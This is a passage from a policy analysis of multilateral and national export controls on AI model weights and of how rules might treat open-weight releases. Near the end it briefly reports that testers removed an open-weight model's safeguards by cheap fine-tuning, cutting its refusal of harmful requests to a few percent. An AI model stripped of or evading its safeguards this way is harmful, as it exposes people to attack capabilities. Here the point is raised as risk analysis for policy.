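The proposals that failed were more important. SIPRI reports that members have rejected several major additions since 2022 and that Russia has been vetoing new items. Members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, among other subjects, and several governments later controlled these items on their own.

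Russia would probably block a general entry on weights too. According to CSIS, Russia uses its Wassenaar membership to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to stop proposals that could harm its interests. An entry on weights would formally apply to every destination, but most members would refuse licenses for Russia. Russia has no known developer near the frontier, so the entry would restrict few Russian exports but might cut off a source of supply. Russia might accept a narrow entry meant to keep weights from terrorists, since keeping arms and dual-use goods from them is already one of Wassenaar's purposes.

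The other members can't expel Russia because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's vote. CSIS also warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members, so that the regime would lose several countries instead of one.

### Parallel national controls

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", either by excluding Russia or by carrying on without it, but reached no conclusion. Meanwhile, governments had begun to copy each other's controls.

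In an early case from February 2023, the United States was close to a deal under which Japan and the Netherlands would restrict sales of certain chipmaking machines to China. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee that this was probably a first since the Cold War. He explained in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* that allies had not otherwise joined to control specific items for one country outside the export control regimes, except in response to an invasion. The deal was narrower than the American rules, so Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell some things to China that their American competitors could not.

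By CSIS's count, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and others also tightened national controls on quantum computers, advanced semiconductors or both between February and October 2024. On September 6, BIS added its own controls and a license exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not all of them for all 24 technologies.

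Governments could use the same method for weights. If the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan each listed closed models in wording close to 4E091's, and BIS added an exception like the one from 2024, the San Francisco company could send its weights to Tokyo without an American license. Its Tokyo office would need a Japanese license to send them on to Cairo, and a Japanese developer would face the same requirement as its American competitor.

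The scheme depends on the governments' texts matching. If Japan set its threshold at 10^27 training operations and the United States at 10^26, a Japanese company could freely export a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, but an American company could not. The governments would also have to raise their thresholds at about the same time, with no regime to coordinate the change.

The European Union has an additional problem because goods, including files, generally move freely among its members. If France listed weights and Poland did not, a French company could send a copy to Warsaw and export it from there without a license. The European Commission calls this "forum shopping," according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). To do this with a machine tool, a company would have to ship it across Europe, but it could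 send a file of weights in minutes.

EU law offers a partial remedy. Member states report their national lists to the Commission, which publishes them together. Any other member can then require a license for an item on those lists (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Poland could use this power to apply the French entry, but it would not have to.

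### Listing by the whole EU after a veto

In 2025, the Commission found a way to list items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar for all 27 EU members at once. Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the EU list, but changes must be "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments", as quoted by Mondaq, that members have accepted in the regimes. Because of Russia's veto, there was no Wassenaar commitment on the blocked items.

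The members therefore made one themselves. On May 23, 2025, they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement," according to the recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission adopted the new list on September 8, and the European Parliament had two months to object. The list took effect on November 15 and covers items including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. A second round took effect on November 20, 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, lists additions that include more chipmaking equipment and integrated circuits but no AI models.

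The EU's 2025 procedure took less than six months to go from the members' commitment to binding law, compared with perhaps 20 months for an uncontested Wassenaar entry. However, this comparison overstates the EU procedure's speed advantage, because governments had already spent years discussing the blocked items.

The Commission may also lack the power to add weights to the EU control list. It says it cannot adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on cybersurveillance items, because the member states, not the Commission, belong to regimes such as Wassenaar. The claim that all 27 member states accepted the 2025 commitments as Wassenaar members is already a little strained, since Cyprus is not a member. A similar claim about weights would be harder to defend if nobody had proposed them at Wassenaar. A government that wanted the EU to list weights might therefore do well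 to propose them there first, even if it expected Russia to object.

The regulation may change. The Commission asked the public between July and October 2026 whether the regulation was still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). An amendment could give the Commission clear power to list items that one regime member has blocked.

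An EU entry would create a problem for the United States, which treated France as a trusted ally under 4E091 but not Poland. Most items on the EU list can move between member states without a license, and only those in a separate annex of particularly sensitive items need one, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). If American companies could freely send weights to France, EU law would let a French customer pass them to Poland. The United States would have to trust all 27 countries, persuade the EU to put weights in the annex, or keep enforcing its own reexport rules inside Europe.

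### A fifth regime

Wolf and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a more permanent arrangement in WorldECR (2022), a trade journal. They wanted the main technology-producing democracies to found a new regime alongside the existing four. It would adopt controls that Russia was blocking elsewhere and address problems outside the old regimes' mandates, such as China's use of civilian technology to strengthen its military.

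Wolf and Weinstein expected the project to fail if the members tried to do everything at once. They suggested that governments first put the controls they had already imposed on Russia into a common document, then write a charter, and then quickly agree on one new control. For that control, they proposed requiring a license for unlisted items going to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

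For weights, that first control might be more useful than a list entry. It would let members stop the sale of a closed model to a supplier of the Chinese army without defining a frontier model or updating a threshold. It would not help if the buyer hid its military connections, which is easier when the product is a file the buyer can copy and pass on.

In return, members would reduce export restrictions among themselves, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from member countries. A developer in Paris that had trained its model on American-controlled chips would then deal with French licensing officers instead of American ones.

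Wolf later listed nine objections he had heard to the idea. One was that allies have no incentive to join and restrict their own companies when they could let the United States restrict only American ones. Another was that China might retaliate against countries that depend on its trade. Wolf considered the objections valid but not insurmountable. Governments have been less enthusiastic, and SIPRI finds that proposals for alternative arrangements have won little support. It takes this as evidence that the existing regimes still do something no other body does.

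### Legal authority outside the United States

Wolf told the Senate in 2023 that most allies generally lacked the power to impose export controls outside the regimes. European governments had to fit their export controls on Russia into sanctions law. The parallel controls of 2024 and 2025 show that several allies now have the authority to list an item that Wassenaar has not adopted.

| Jurisdiction | Could it list weights without a Wassenaar decision? |
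|---|---|
| EU as a whole | Probably, if all 27 members accepted a commitment, but open to legal challenge |
| Individual EU members | Yes, for reasons of public security |
| United Kingdom | Yes |
| Japan | Probably |
| South Korea | Uncertain |

The United Kingdom amends its export control list through domestic regulations. The published list uses a code letter to mark entries that come from a multilateral regime, and it can also include purely national entries (UK government, 2025). In March 2024, the UK used national entries to restrict exports of quantum computers and other emerging technologies.

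Japan expanded its controls in September 2024, and its government describes such measures as a way to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement." This suggests that Japan could add weights in the same way, although it has so far used the power mainly for equipment. South Korea was not among the eleven countries that qualified for the American exception in 2024. Its Foreign Trade Act has traditionally tied the control list to the international regimes, so it is less clear that South Korea could add weights on the basis of an agreement among a few allies.

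Most of these governments could more easily adopt a control that covers every destination than one that names China. Wolf and Weinstein noted that, apart from the measures against Russia and Belarus, allied laws mostly did not permit country-specific controls. The worldwide license requirement in 4E091 would fit this limit fairly well.

### How small a group could be effective

The United States could do most of what is needed to keep closed weights from leaving their developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are all American. A control without the United States would achieve very little. If the United Kingdom required a license to export weights from a data center in London, an American company could send the same file to the same customer from Oregon.

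The United States would want partners to police copies stored abroad. American law covers reexports, but American investigators can't search a server in Dublin or Singapore without local help. Partners would also apply the control to their own developers, which would matter more once some of those developers reached its threshold. The useful group would therefore be the United States, the countries where its companies store weights, and any other country with a developer close to the frontier.

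Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chain for AI and semiconductors that the State Department launched in December 2025, comes close to the group of governments that would have to agree. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* lists the seven countries in its title, along with the United Arab Emirates and Australia, among those behind the initiative's declaration. Three of the nine (Singapore, Israel and the Emirates) are outside Wassenaar, and their help would be useful for a control on weights. However, the Netherlands is the only EU member in the group, so the gap in the EU's internal market would remain.

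A group of governments that excludes China could not keep AI capabilities from spreading for long, because Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. That delay could still give companies and governments time to fix software flaws or prepare other defenses. To prevent the spread for longer, China would have to stop its own developers from publishing their weights, which is a much bigger step than requiring licenses to export closed weights.

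### China's own plans

Chinese officials have been meeting since June 2026 with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The talks cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. The options ranged from registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. As of July, the government had not made a decision. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight release, so any restriction evidently did not prevent it.

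China would likely use its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that the measures could become part of the catalogue's next revision. In 2020 China used the catalogue to restrict some AI technology for interacting with users and technology for recommending content to individual users. Many observers connected the restriction on recommendation technology to the possible sale of TikTok. Those entries cover particular functions, so they would not control the weights of general-purpose models as a class.

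China can restrict technology exports on broad grounds, including national security, the public interest and public morality, according to CSET's 2025 translation of the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. It could therefore list weights without showing that they have a military use, and those grounds do not require it to exempt published models.

If China kept its best models at home, an American or allied control would work better. Buyers elsewhere would have no equally strong model to download, and American companies could no longer complain that Chinese competitors would take their customers. This would not require an agreement between the two sides. But China could relax its control whenever it wanted to win foreign users, and SIPRI notes that China has suddenly imposed and quickly withdrawn other export controls. An allied government would be unwise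 to base a permanent rule on the assumption that China will keep its models at home.

### What the United States and China have in common

After a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control," and neither statement mentions model weights.

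The United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every country to control exports that could help produce weapons of mass destruction. The two governments could agree that this duty extends to unpublished models specialized in biological weapons, and each could enforce it under its own law. China also says it values the multilateral export control regimes. SIPRI points to a Chinese white paper from late 2025 that stresses China's work in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contact with the other three regimes.

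The American and Chinese governments each want to protect their own companies' weights from theft, but each would gain from a copy of the other's. American officials would therefore be very unlikely to share details of their companies' security with Beijing. The incident channel could still help if a criminal group stole a model, since both governments would want to know who had it.

### Whether a smaller group could agree

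A control adopted by a few allies is more realistic than a Wassenaar listing. Governments have already adopted parallel controls on quantum computers and chips without Russia's agreement, and the EU has twice listed items that were blocked at Wassenaar. Few allied companies have a closed model near the frontier, so a high threshold would have little effect on most allies' industries. The United States could also offer allies relief from its extraterritorial rules, which would benefit any country that trains models on chips subject to US export controls.

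This plan depends on American leadership, which is currently missing. The United States would first have to restore its own control on closed model weights. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments in March 2025. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would push partner countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, but some American observers expect even that effort to fail unless the government resumes serious negotiations.

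Allies also have reasons to be wary. In June 2026 Commerce's order on two Claude models cut off their users without warning. The Dutch government had earlier cooperated with Washington on controls for ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but in October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended its restrictions to two older generations of machines that only ASML makes. A country that agrees to license weights at 10^26 operations might reasonably worry that the United States would extend the controls to remote access a year later.

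Controls on chipmaking equipment are also a weaker precedent than they look. Japan and the Netherlands make machines that China cannot easily replace, so their participation made a large difference. Most allies have no comparable position in frontier models, while China is a leading supplier of open-weight ones. By joining controls on model weights, these allies would risk Chinese retaliation to help protect an American lead that lasts a few months.

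The arguments against an agreement are stronger for now, mainly because no government with frontier closed models is asking for one. But the legal obstacles are smaller than they were in 2022, and an agreement that set a standard for storing weights securely and eased transfers among the countries that met it would offer allies more than a restriction alone. A serious theft could also change the politics quickly, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in 2022, when more than 30 countries began to impose coordinated controls on Russia within weeks. But if governments waited for a frontier model to be stolen before acting, the new control could protect only the next model.

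## What a multilateral listing would mean for open release

Governments that listed model weights would have to decide how to treat developers who publish them. They could keep the usual exemption for public information, withdraw it for weights, or require permission before a first release. Suppose the San Francisco company from the earlier examples has trained a model above the listed threshold and wants to post the weights on a public website, where anyone can download and share them.

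| Action | Exemption kept | Exemption withdrawn | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends an early copy to a partner in Toronto | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| The company posts the weights publicly | Free in the US, unclear in the EU | Controlled | Controlled |
| An American user sends the posted file to Cairo | Free | Controlled | Free |
| An American user sends Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to Cairo | Free | Controlled | Free |

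The table ignores license exceptions, and the last row assumes that K3.1 Pro is above the threshold.

### Keeping the exemption

A regime that copied 4E091 would keep the exemption for openly released weights. The exemption would also apply by default, because software and technology "in the public domain" are generally exempt from controls, according to SIPRI. Members would have to add wording to the entry to remove the exemption for weights.

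Most of the burden on the San Francisco company would then come in the weeks before the release. Developers often give hosting firms and chipmakers an early copy so that a new model runs well on release day. Sending one to a partner in Toronto would be an ordinary export of unpublished weights. The company could apply for a license, use an exception for allies if there was one, or lose a few days of preparation by letting the partner download the weights with everyone else.

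American export controls might also exempt weights shared with academic reviewers. Section 734.7 of the EAR treats datasets and algorithms as published when an author submits them to a journal's reviewers or a conference's organizers, at home or abroad, intending them to become public if accepted. The section does not mention weights, but a developer could argue that weights submitted with a paper qualify.

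The terms of release would matter too. The law firm WilmerHale expected in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that many open-weight models would fall outside 4E091, "depending on the terms of their license". Those terms are getting stricter. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China noted that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a clause limits commercial use but not redistribution, so the weights probably still count as published. But each member of a regime would interpret the definition of "published" for itself. The entry could prevent disagreements by stating which restrictions are compatible with publication.

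#### Whether the first upload is an export

The Wassenaar lists define public-domain software and technology as that which "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Model weights have not yet been made available when a developer starts uploading them, so on a strict reading the public-domain exemption covers everyone who downloads them afterward but not the developer. On a looser reading, the upload publishes and exports the weights at the same time, so no controlled file leaves the country. The regime's text does not specify which reading applies.

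BIS uses the looser reading for dual-use items, so the San Francisco company could post its weights without a license. The State Department, which licenses exports of military items under separate rules, has taken the stricter view. In June 2015 it proposed adding to those rules an explicit ban on putting controlled technical data into the public domain without authorization, and said this was already the law. It never adopted the wording. A contractor that wanted to publish the weights of a tank-recognition model would be unwise to rely on BIS's reading.

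A developer in Paris would have more reason to worry, because the EU's Dual-Use Regulation treats making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union as exporting, and a public upload does that. The regulation's definition of the public domain follows Wassenaar's.

The closest European precedent is a Dutch dispute over whether publishing virus research required an export license. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish his methods in *Science*. The Dutch government insisted that he needed a license because the EU list covers technology related to the virus, and it granted him one in April 2012. His institution went to court to establish that he had not needed it. A district court ruled against the institution in 2013, and an appeals court set that judgment aside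 in 2015 without deciding whether a license had been necessary. A government could use the Dutch reasoning to require a license from a developer of open-weight models.

An allied entry that kept the exemption should therefore specify whether it covers first publication. Otherwise the Paris developer might need a license to publish weights when its American competitor would not, even though both governments would believe they were applying the same text.

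### Withdrawing the exemption

If governments withdrew the exemption for published weights, a model's weights would remain controlled after a company posted them, and posting them would amount to exporting them everywhere. A student in Boston who sent the downloaded weights to a friend in Cairo would also need a license, even if the model were Chinese, because the EAR cover items located in the United States regardless of their origin.

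The United States has withdrawn the exemption for two kinds of files, encryption software and files for making firearms.

#### Encryption software

In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption products from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Under his order, the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value. Commerce then required a license to post encryption source code on a website that people abroad could freely reach, but not to print the same code in a book.

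In the 1990s, programmers got around US export controls on encryption software by printing the source code, which the controls did not cover on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of source code for PGP, an American email encryption program, and rebuilt the software from them. This would not work for a frontier model, because a trillion weights, printed a thousand to a page, would fill two million 500-page books.

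In January 2000 Commerce dropped the license requirement for publicly available encryption source code. Developers could post it freely after emailing the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard cryptography but kept it for non-standard methods. The exemption is still narrower for encryption than for other software, but the licensing requirement for posted code lasted only a little over three years.

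Wassenaar's members removed the exemption for retail sales of encryption software but kept the one for public-domain software. A regime that withdrew the public-domain exemption for model weights would treat them more strictly than Wassenaar treats encryption.

Under the terms that survived, the San Francisco company would only have to email BIS when it posted its weights. This would take almost no effort, and officials would have a record of frontier releases without having to follow the news. The email would not stop a dangerous release or give anyone time to prepare for one. Governments could ask for it 30 days in advance, which would help network defenders more.

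#### Files for printing firearms

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files that let anyone with a suitable 3D printer make a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the company to take them down. After years of litigation, the department settled with the company in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan.

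When the government moved many firearms to the Commerce list in 2020, BIS added a paragraph to section 734.7. Under it, a file posted online remains controlled if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism). A court order delayed the change for these files until 2021. The license requirement has stayed in force since then, unlike the one for encryption source code. But it can't remove the copies of the 2013 files that were already on computers around the world.

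BIS distinguished information for people from files for machines. A technical drawing of a pistol can be exempt once it is public, but instructions that a 3D printer can carry out directly are not. Weights belong with the machine files because hardly anyone reads them, and a computer can run them once it has the architecture and enough memory.

The comparison is also weaker because model weights have many uses. A file for printing a pistol has one main use, so controlling it interferes with little else. A model that can write attack code can also translate menus and summarize medical records, and a license requirement would apply to its weights as a whole.

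Withdrawing the exemption would also require governments to control transfers they cannot see. They could enforce the rule against the San Francisco company, large cloud providers and the sites that host open-weight models, but not against thousands of users with copies on their own drives. An export control doesn't apply to someone who misuses the model within their own country, a weakness that Just Security also points out.

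### Requiring permission to publish

A government could instead focus on the first release. The San Francisco company would submit its model for testing, and an agency would decide whether the company could publish the weights. If the agency approved, the file would enter the public domain and nobody would need a license to pass it on. This would avoid most of the enforcement problem, since only the developer and a few partners have the weights before release.

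Australia, a Wassenaar member, already has a milder version in its defence trade law. Its researchers need approval to publish listed military technology. They can publish listed dual-use technology without approval, but the defence minister can prohibit a specific publication on security grounds. A similar power over weights would not affect most developers, but the minister would need to know about a release beforehand to block it.

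A regime could not create a permission system for open release just by adding an entry to its control list. Wassenaar's lists describe items, and members set their own licensing procedures, so each government would need its own law on publication and an understanding with the others about how to apply it.

The agency would also need a standard for refusing permission. NTIA's 2024 report for the Commerce Department analyzed the marginal risks and benefits of open release, meaning those it adds compared with the alternatives. Under that approach, reviewers would compare the San Francisco company's model with Kimi K3.1 Pro and other models that anyone can already download. If the company's model was no better at designing pathogens or breaking into networks, refusing permission would not make anyone safer.

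Licensing would also take time, since the EAR allow 90 days to resolve an ordinary application. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a 90-day review would use up most of a frontier model's lead over published models. A developer competing with other open-weight companies might lose its market while it waited.

The current American review of frontier models is voluntary and largely secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the framework should also apply to open-weight models. It described an industry campaign against restrictions on open models and agreed that banning them would be "a terrible idea", but saw this as no reason to exempt their developers from duties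 to reduce foreseeable risks.

#### The encryption cases

Requiring permission before publication raises a serious free speech problem in American law, because courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. The best-known rulings on how this applies to software come from disputes over export controls on encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued in 1995, and a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in May 1999. According to an article in Lawfare, the panel reasoned that programmers write source code for people to analyze and understand as well as for computers. It rejected the government's argument that expression loses First Amendment protection if it is at all functional. The panel also objected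 to the licensing system because it gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. The court set aside the panel's decision when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government relaxed its rules before those judges could decide the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computer law. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed. *Junger* is still good law, but it leaves a government with a strong enough interest plenty of room to regulate what code does.

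#### Whether weights are speech

Both decisions depended on people being able to read source code, and people can't read weights in the same way. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, but a developer who posts two terabytes of them is mainly giving others something to run.

A Lawfare essay defending regulation argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a law can restrict sending them because of the dangerous capabilities they enable. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

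The first view seems stronger for a rule about releasing files. A model's answers may deserve protection, or its users may have a right to receive them, even if not every copy of the weights is a statement by the developer. It would still be risky to write a law that depends on courts agreeing, because no appeals court has decided the question for weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats it as a question about the boundary between function and expression.

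In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless.

The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in 1965 in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it must go to court itself and carry the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. Under similar rules, the agency might have 30 days to test the San Francisco company's model. If it did nothing, the company could publish on day 31. To block the release, the agency would have to convince a judge that publication would cause serious harm.

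Under BIS's ordinary licensing process, an exporter has to apply and wait, and may appeal a refusal only within the Commerce Department. ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court. BIS could not expect this process to survive a legal challenge if it were extended to publication, so Congress would probably have to write a separate procedure.

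A drawback of Vagle's approach is that a judge would have to assess evidence about a model's ability to design weapons within weeks, and some of that evidence would be secret. If the judge wrongly allowed the release, nobody could reverse it. However, a system without the protections Vagle proposes might collapse on its first contested case, perhaps the one that mattered most. The American outcome would also matter to allies, since most developers whose models are ahead of the published ones are in the United States.

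### Why ECRA has no exemption for information

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, has barred the president since 1988 from regulating trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress added this limit, known as the Berman Amendment, after officials used embargoes to stop publications at the border. ECRA has no equivalent, but the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order explains that section 734.7 of the EAR plays a parallel role and that both provisions broadly reflect First Amendment values.

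The laws probably differ because they restrict different things. Sanctions mostly restrict money and trade, and can do so without restricting books, but export controls are partly meant to restrict information. ECRA covers technology such as jet engine blueprints, which are informational material in the ordinary sense, so an exemption as broad as the Berman Amendment would defeat much of ECRA's purpose. Congress recognized this conflict in the sanctions statute, where it excluded from the exemption certain information controlled under the export control law of the time.

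The exemption for published weights is set by regulation, so BIS could narrow it without a vote in Congress, as it did for firearm files. A developer that objected would have to argue that the change was unconstitutional.

### When developers outside the group publish

None of the three designs binds a developer in a country that has not adopted it. If an American agency refused the San Francisco company permission, people who wanted its model could immediately download a Chinese one instead.

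Many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on November 20, 2026, that firms from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting these models because they are cheap, customizable and competitive. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading public repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes the first part of the report. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

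Trade in openly released models is nearly invisible to regulators because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. Anysphere based the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model.

The report also shows that penalizing the developer achieves little. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American items. The listing limits what Zhipu can buy from Americans, but Zhipu can still give its models away. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five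 months earlier.

#### Where controls can still work

Khawam is right that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, because weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running a large model takes equipment and often help from other companies.

Chips are the most obvious chokepoint. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. A government that controls such chips can make it harder for a foreign military to serve the model to thousands of analysts. It can do much less about a criminal who needs to run only one copy and rents 20 chips for a weekend, or who uses a smaller model. Cloud companies could check customers who rent that much computing power, but only where the law or their own policies require it.

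Chips are needed both to train models and to run them, so controlling chips can delay the next open-weight release and limit the use of the last one. A government can do both without controlling published weights.

#### American proposals in 2025 and 2026

The US government has moved away from restricting its own developers' open releases. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier and suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them.

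Attention has since shifted to Chinese models. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions could cut a company off from banks and customers. But the Berman Amendment protects imports as well as exports of informational materials, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A user who downloaded Moonshot's weights for free could make a similar argument, though weights resemble a film or a book less than TikTok's videos do.

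The House chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American initiative to build open-weight models and a standard for tracing where models come from, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government can enforce such rules on use and purchasing against its own contractors more easily than it can stop downloads. The chairmen did not propose export controls on American open-weight models. One of them, John Moolenaar, had co-sponsored a 2024 bill to make it easier for Commerce to control exports of AI models, so his support for American open weights is some evidence of how much the debate has changed.

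Broader restrictions would raise practical doubts as well as legal ones. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asked whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

China could change this situation by restricting its own open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading too much into President Xi's July call to "encourage open source and openness". In the same speech, Xi asked for stronger risk awareness and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

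### The case for keeping the exemption

In 2025, BIS listed benefits of open weights to researchers and small firms. Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to another company. The digital rights group CDT (2024) argued for such benefits partly from the long experience with open source software.

Governments could preserve some benefits of open release under a stricter rule by giving approved researchers private copies. But officials would choose the researchers, and an outsider who suspected a flaw nobody else had thought of would have to persuade them before investigating it. Private access also would not help hospitals or small firms.

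A related argument concerns competition. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will build on open ones. If the United States shut down its open-weight development, they would build on Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes China's strategy as giving the weights away, selling the products around them and owning the resulting dependency. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives.

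This is a strong argument against a broad restriction, but people can easily overstate what American users would lose today. In the ranking that the House committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies choose Chinese models mostly because American developers keep their best weights closed, which no export control made them do. Keeping the exemption allows American developers to compete in open-weight models but gives them no incentive to do so. For that reason, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

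Network defenders also benefit from open models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Attackers get the same models, so the net effect depends on which side uses them faster. A company that can patch its software within days may be more secure overall, while a hospital with old equipment may not.

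### The case for narrowing it

The main reason to narrow the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights, even if the developer later finds a dangerous weakness in them. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also bypass an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so careful training before release offers only weak protection.

Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Bot Mutiny reports an assessment of Zhipu's model in which testers cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. The House chairmen likewise estimated the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Any government deciding whether to allow a release should therefore assess what the model can do without its safeguards.

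Supporters of the exemption can correctly reply that no allied rule would have stopped Zhipu, a Chinese company. But this argument does not apply to a model that is well ahead of everything people can download. If an American developer had published a model as capable as Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers could have used it five months before Zhipu's model offered them something comparable. A requirement to get permission could have prevented that release, giving companies those five months to repair their software.

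It does apply to almost every other model, and requiring permission for those would delay the developer and deprive users of a choice. This suggests keeping the exemption in general and requiring a quick review before a first release only if the model is clearly ahead of published models in a specific dangerous capability, such as cyberattacks. The threshold would rise with the best published model, as in Note 2 of 4E091, but would be based on tests of that capability instead of training operations or general benchmarks.

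The rule would have the same practical problems as any capability test. Governments would also have to agree on the tests, or a developer could release its weights from whichever member had the easiest ones. At present the review would rarely apply, because the companies with models that far ahead do not publish their weights. It would be a precaution in case one of them began to, or a new developer that intended to publish reached the frontier.
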